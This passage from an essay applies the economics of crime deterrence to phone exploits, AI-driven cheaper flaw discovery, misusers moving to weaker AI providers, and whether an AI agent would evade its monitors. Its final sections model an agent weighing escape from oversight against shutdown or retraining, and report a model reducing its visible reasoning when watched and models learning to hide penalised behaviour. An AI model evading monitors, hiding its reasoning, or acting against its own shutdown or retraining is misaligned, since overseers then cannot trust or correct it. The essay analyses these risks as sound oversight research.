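The attacker would do better to pick out those 100 in advance, but this is difficult. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to succeed when only one target in 10,000 is worth attacking. This attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. By comparison, even after decades of research and millions of examples, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

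Even a successful break-in may not bring in much money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a "mule", who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two thefts. Herley therefore thinks the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits this kind of crime, much as bank accounts limited the sale of counterfeit software.

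These arguments don't apply to an attacker who has already chosen a victim. Someone who wants a particular person's account can spend $1 to learn the dog's name and try it as the password, and the average over a million strangers is irrelevant. Herley limits the argument to crime for profit, and notes that the profit constraint disappears if an attack costs nothing or the prize is infinitely valuable. The defender then has to block every attack, as traditional security advice assumes. But with two billion people online, even two million attackers would have 1,000 potential victims each, so very few people can face an attacker who never gives up.

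### What phone hacking costs

Attackers who will pay almost anything can buy working attacks that exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Brokers buy these attacks and usually resell them to government agencies or their contractors. Some brokers publish the most they will pay, which gives a rough record of how the cost of breaking into a phone changes as phones become more secure.

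*New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* reports that in 2015 a broker called Zerodium offered up to $1 million for ways into iPhones, and that three years later a competitor, Crowdfense, offered $3 million. Crowdfense's 2024 price list offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android ones, and 9to5Mac found that all its prices had risen since 2019. That list was still current when TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed the market in early 2026. By then Advanced Security Solutions, the startup in the first article's title, had offered $20 million for a tool that could hack any smartphone.

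The rise from $1 million to $7 million in nine years works out to about 24% a year. Better security is part of the reason. When Zerodium raised its top Android price to $2.5 million in 2019, it said that complete attacks on Android had become very hard and slow to develop, according to Security Affairs. But it cut its iPhone price by $500,000 at the same time, so prices did not rise steadily. Demand has also grown. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw has no intrinsic price, only a value to a particular buyer. Prices can therefore rise because more governments want to hack phones, even if hacking them has not become harder.

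The price lists are also advertisements, and they give maximum offers rather than completed sales. SecurityWeek reports that the head of Operation Zero, a Russian broker, thought Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists suggested. Without figures for what Apple and Google spent on phone security over the same years, we can't calculate how much exploit prices rose for each extra dollar of security spending.

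A large rise in the price of phone attacks didn't end the trade in them. Crowdfense set aside $30 million for buying attacks in 2024, while Google paid about $17 million in 2025 to everyone who reported flaws in its products, according to ForkLog. The high price is probably enough protection for most phone owners, since nobody would spend $7 million to read their messages. It protects them less if the buyer uses the same tool on 1,000 phones, at $7,000 each, although every use gives the phone's maker another chance to discover the flaw. The price may not protect a dissident at all if a government badly wants to watch them.

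### Prices that fall as tools improve

A price that deters an evader today may not deter them next year. Suppose better tools halve the cost of evasion every six months and the defender does nothing. The $14,000 price falls below $5,000 after about nine months, when it no longer deters the second evader, and returns to $60 in just under four years.

Some costs have recently fallen much faster than that. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, asked seven publicly available AI models to find a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint reports that the models could not find it in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September.

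This was a single flaw that Xint already knew was there, so the price leaves out all the searching an attacker would do where there was nothing to find. A flaw is also only the first part of a working attack. The $2 million to $3 million that Crowdfense offers for Chrome is for a complete chain of flaws that takes over the victim's device. But Google's analysts conclude more broadly, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws.

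Cheaper searching also helps defenders. In early November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A flaw that AI can find for $4 may not stay secret for long. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the name "half-day" for an undisclosed flaw in software that AI models are searching heavily. Such a flaw still has value, but the buyer has to assume it will lose that value sooner.

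An attacker who needs continuous access has to keep replacing expired methods. If AI cuts the cost of finding each method to a quarter but methods last only a tenth as long, continuous access becomes 2.5 times as expensive, while access for one afternoon costs a quarter of what it did before.

Three weeks after that speech, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency found that AI tools made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The tools were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier. A week later it published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands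 a response* (2026). Attackers may therefore not depend on familiar weaknesses for much longer.

Florêncio and Herley's argument is about known attacks that nobody carries out because they aren't profitable, so making those attacks cheaper could weaken it even if no new ones were invented. If an AI agent could find each dog's name for five cents instead of $1, the attack on a million people would cost $50,000 and make a profit of $50,000. The NCSC gives a real example of the same change, a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found in minutes. Herley's comparison of two million attackers with two billion users also assumed that attackers were people, but one person can now run many agents.

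### Moving to a weaker provider

An evader who finds one company's safeguards too expensive to get around can try another's. If three AI companies' models would serve the evader equally well and cost $14,000, $300 and $60 to misuse, the cost of evasion is $60. It would stay at $60 if the first company made its model twice as expensive to misuse, but would rise to $300 if the third company raised the cost of misusing its model to $1,000. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* includes a "weakest target" game of this kind, in which the attacker picks whoever has the least protection.

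After British banks introduced chip cards, for example, criminals went on cloning the cards and withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection.

Making the best AI model expensive to misuse protects the public, but only to the extent that the model is more useful than the alternatives. Suppose a fraudster would gain $5,000 with the best model and $4,000 with a weaker one, and both cost $60 to misuse. The fraudster picks the best model and makes $4,940. If the cost of misusing that model rises to $14,000, the fraudster switches to the weaker one and makes $3,940. The company with the best model has stopped this fraudster from misusing it, but has reduced the fraudster's profit by only about 20%.

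The NCSC's account suggests that this kind of substitution is already common. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with either cheap, capable open models or commercial ones accessed through illegal resellers. Resellers also weaken bans and identity checks, because the evader never has to open an account with the model's developer.

Some evaders can't switch to an easier target. A thief who wants a particular company's files has to get past that company's defences, but can still choose the weakest way in. An AI agent working inside the company is in a similar position.

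### Could a high price deter an AI agent?

Becker and Herley were writing about people, but their conditions for deterrence are general enough to apply to an AI agent.

In Becker's model, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and they don't need a special kind of character. The model also doesn't assume that they have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. An agent that pursues goals and compares likely outcomes would fit this description. It could have far more to lose than a spammer with a ten-cent account, because a developer who catches it can shut down or retrain every copy the developer controls, and the agent can't open a new account and start again.

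Suppose an agent can expect outcomes worth W to it if it behaves well. If it tries to evade oversight, it gets an outcome worth V with probability s and otherwise loses everything. It should try only if

V > W/s

If s is 2%, as in the earlier example where the first capture was final, success has to be worth more than 50 times what the agent already expects. Becker also notes that a higher income from legal work makes crime less attractive. A developer could increase W by letting a well-behaved agent achieve more of what it wants. If W doubled, success would have to be worth more than 100 times what the agent originally expected.

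The argument against deterrence starts with Herley's two exceptions. An agent has no budget in the ordinary sense, because someone else pays for the computers it runs on, so it may lose nothing by trying unless it gets caught. Herley says it is obvious that a criminal's gain is never infinite, but that claim is about money. Nobody knows how much an agent with some other goal would value a single success. If it valued success at 1,000 times W, a 2% chance of success would be more than enough to justify an attempt.

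The agent may also have little to lose. Developers routinely replace their models, so suppose an agent expects only a 10% chance of keeping W even if it behaves perfectly. If s is 2%, success then has to be worth only five times W, instead of 50, to justify an attempt. An agent that doesn't care what happens to it after capture may try however small its chance.

An agent that needs one complete success, and gains nothing from partial ones, may act like someone who enjoys risk. According to Becker's model, a higher chance of being caught would then deter it more than a harsher penalty. This favours spending on better monitors over threatening severe punishment, if the agent weighs consequences. A model that drifts during training towards whatever its grader scores highly doesn't weigh them. A penalty can still change its behaviour by changing the model itself, but the model may instead learn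 to hide the behaviour, as happened in the experiments with penalised reasoning.

Existing experiments provide little evidence about whether agents respond to the risk of being caught. When GPT-6 Astra knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote less. In Becker's terms, it reduced p, the probability of being caught, and went on offending. But Astra, like METR's agents, was acting on instructions, so neither experiment tested whether an agent would choose not to offend. A better test would leave that choice to the agent and vary both how likely it thinks it is to be caught and what it would lose if it were.

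Even then, a developer would have trouble deciding how hard to make evasion. Researchers could estimate what spam was worth by counting sales, and brokers advertise what they will pay for a way to hack a phone. But no market reveals how much an AI agent would give up to evade a monitor, and an agent planning to do so would have a reason to lie about it.
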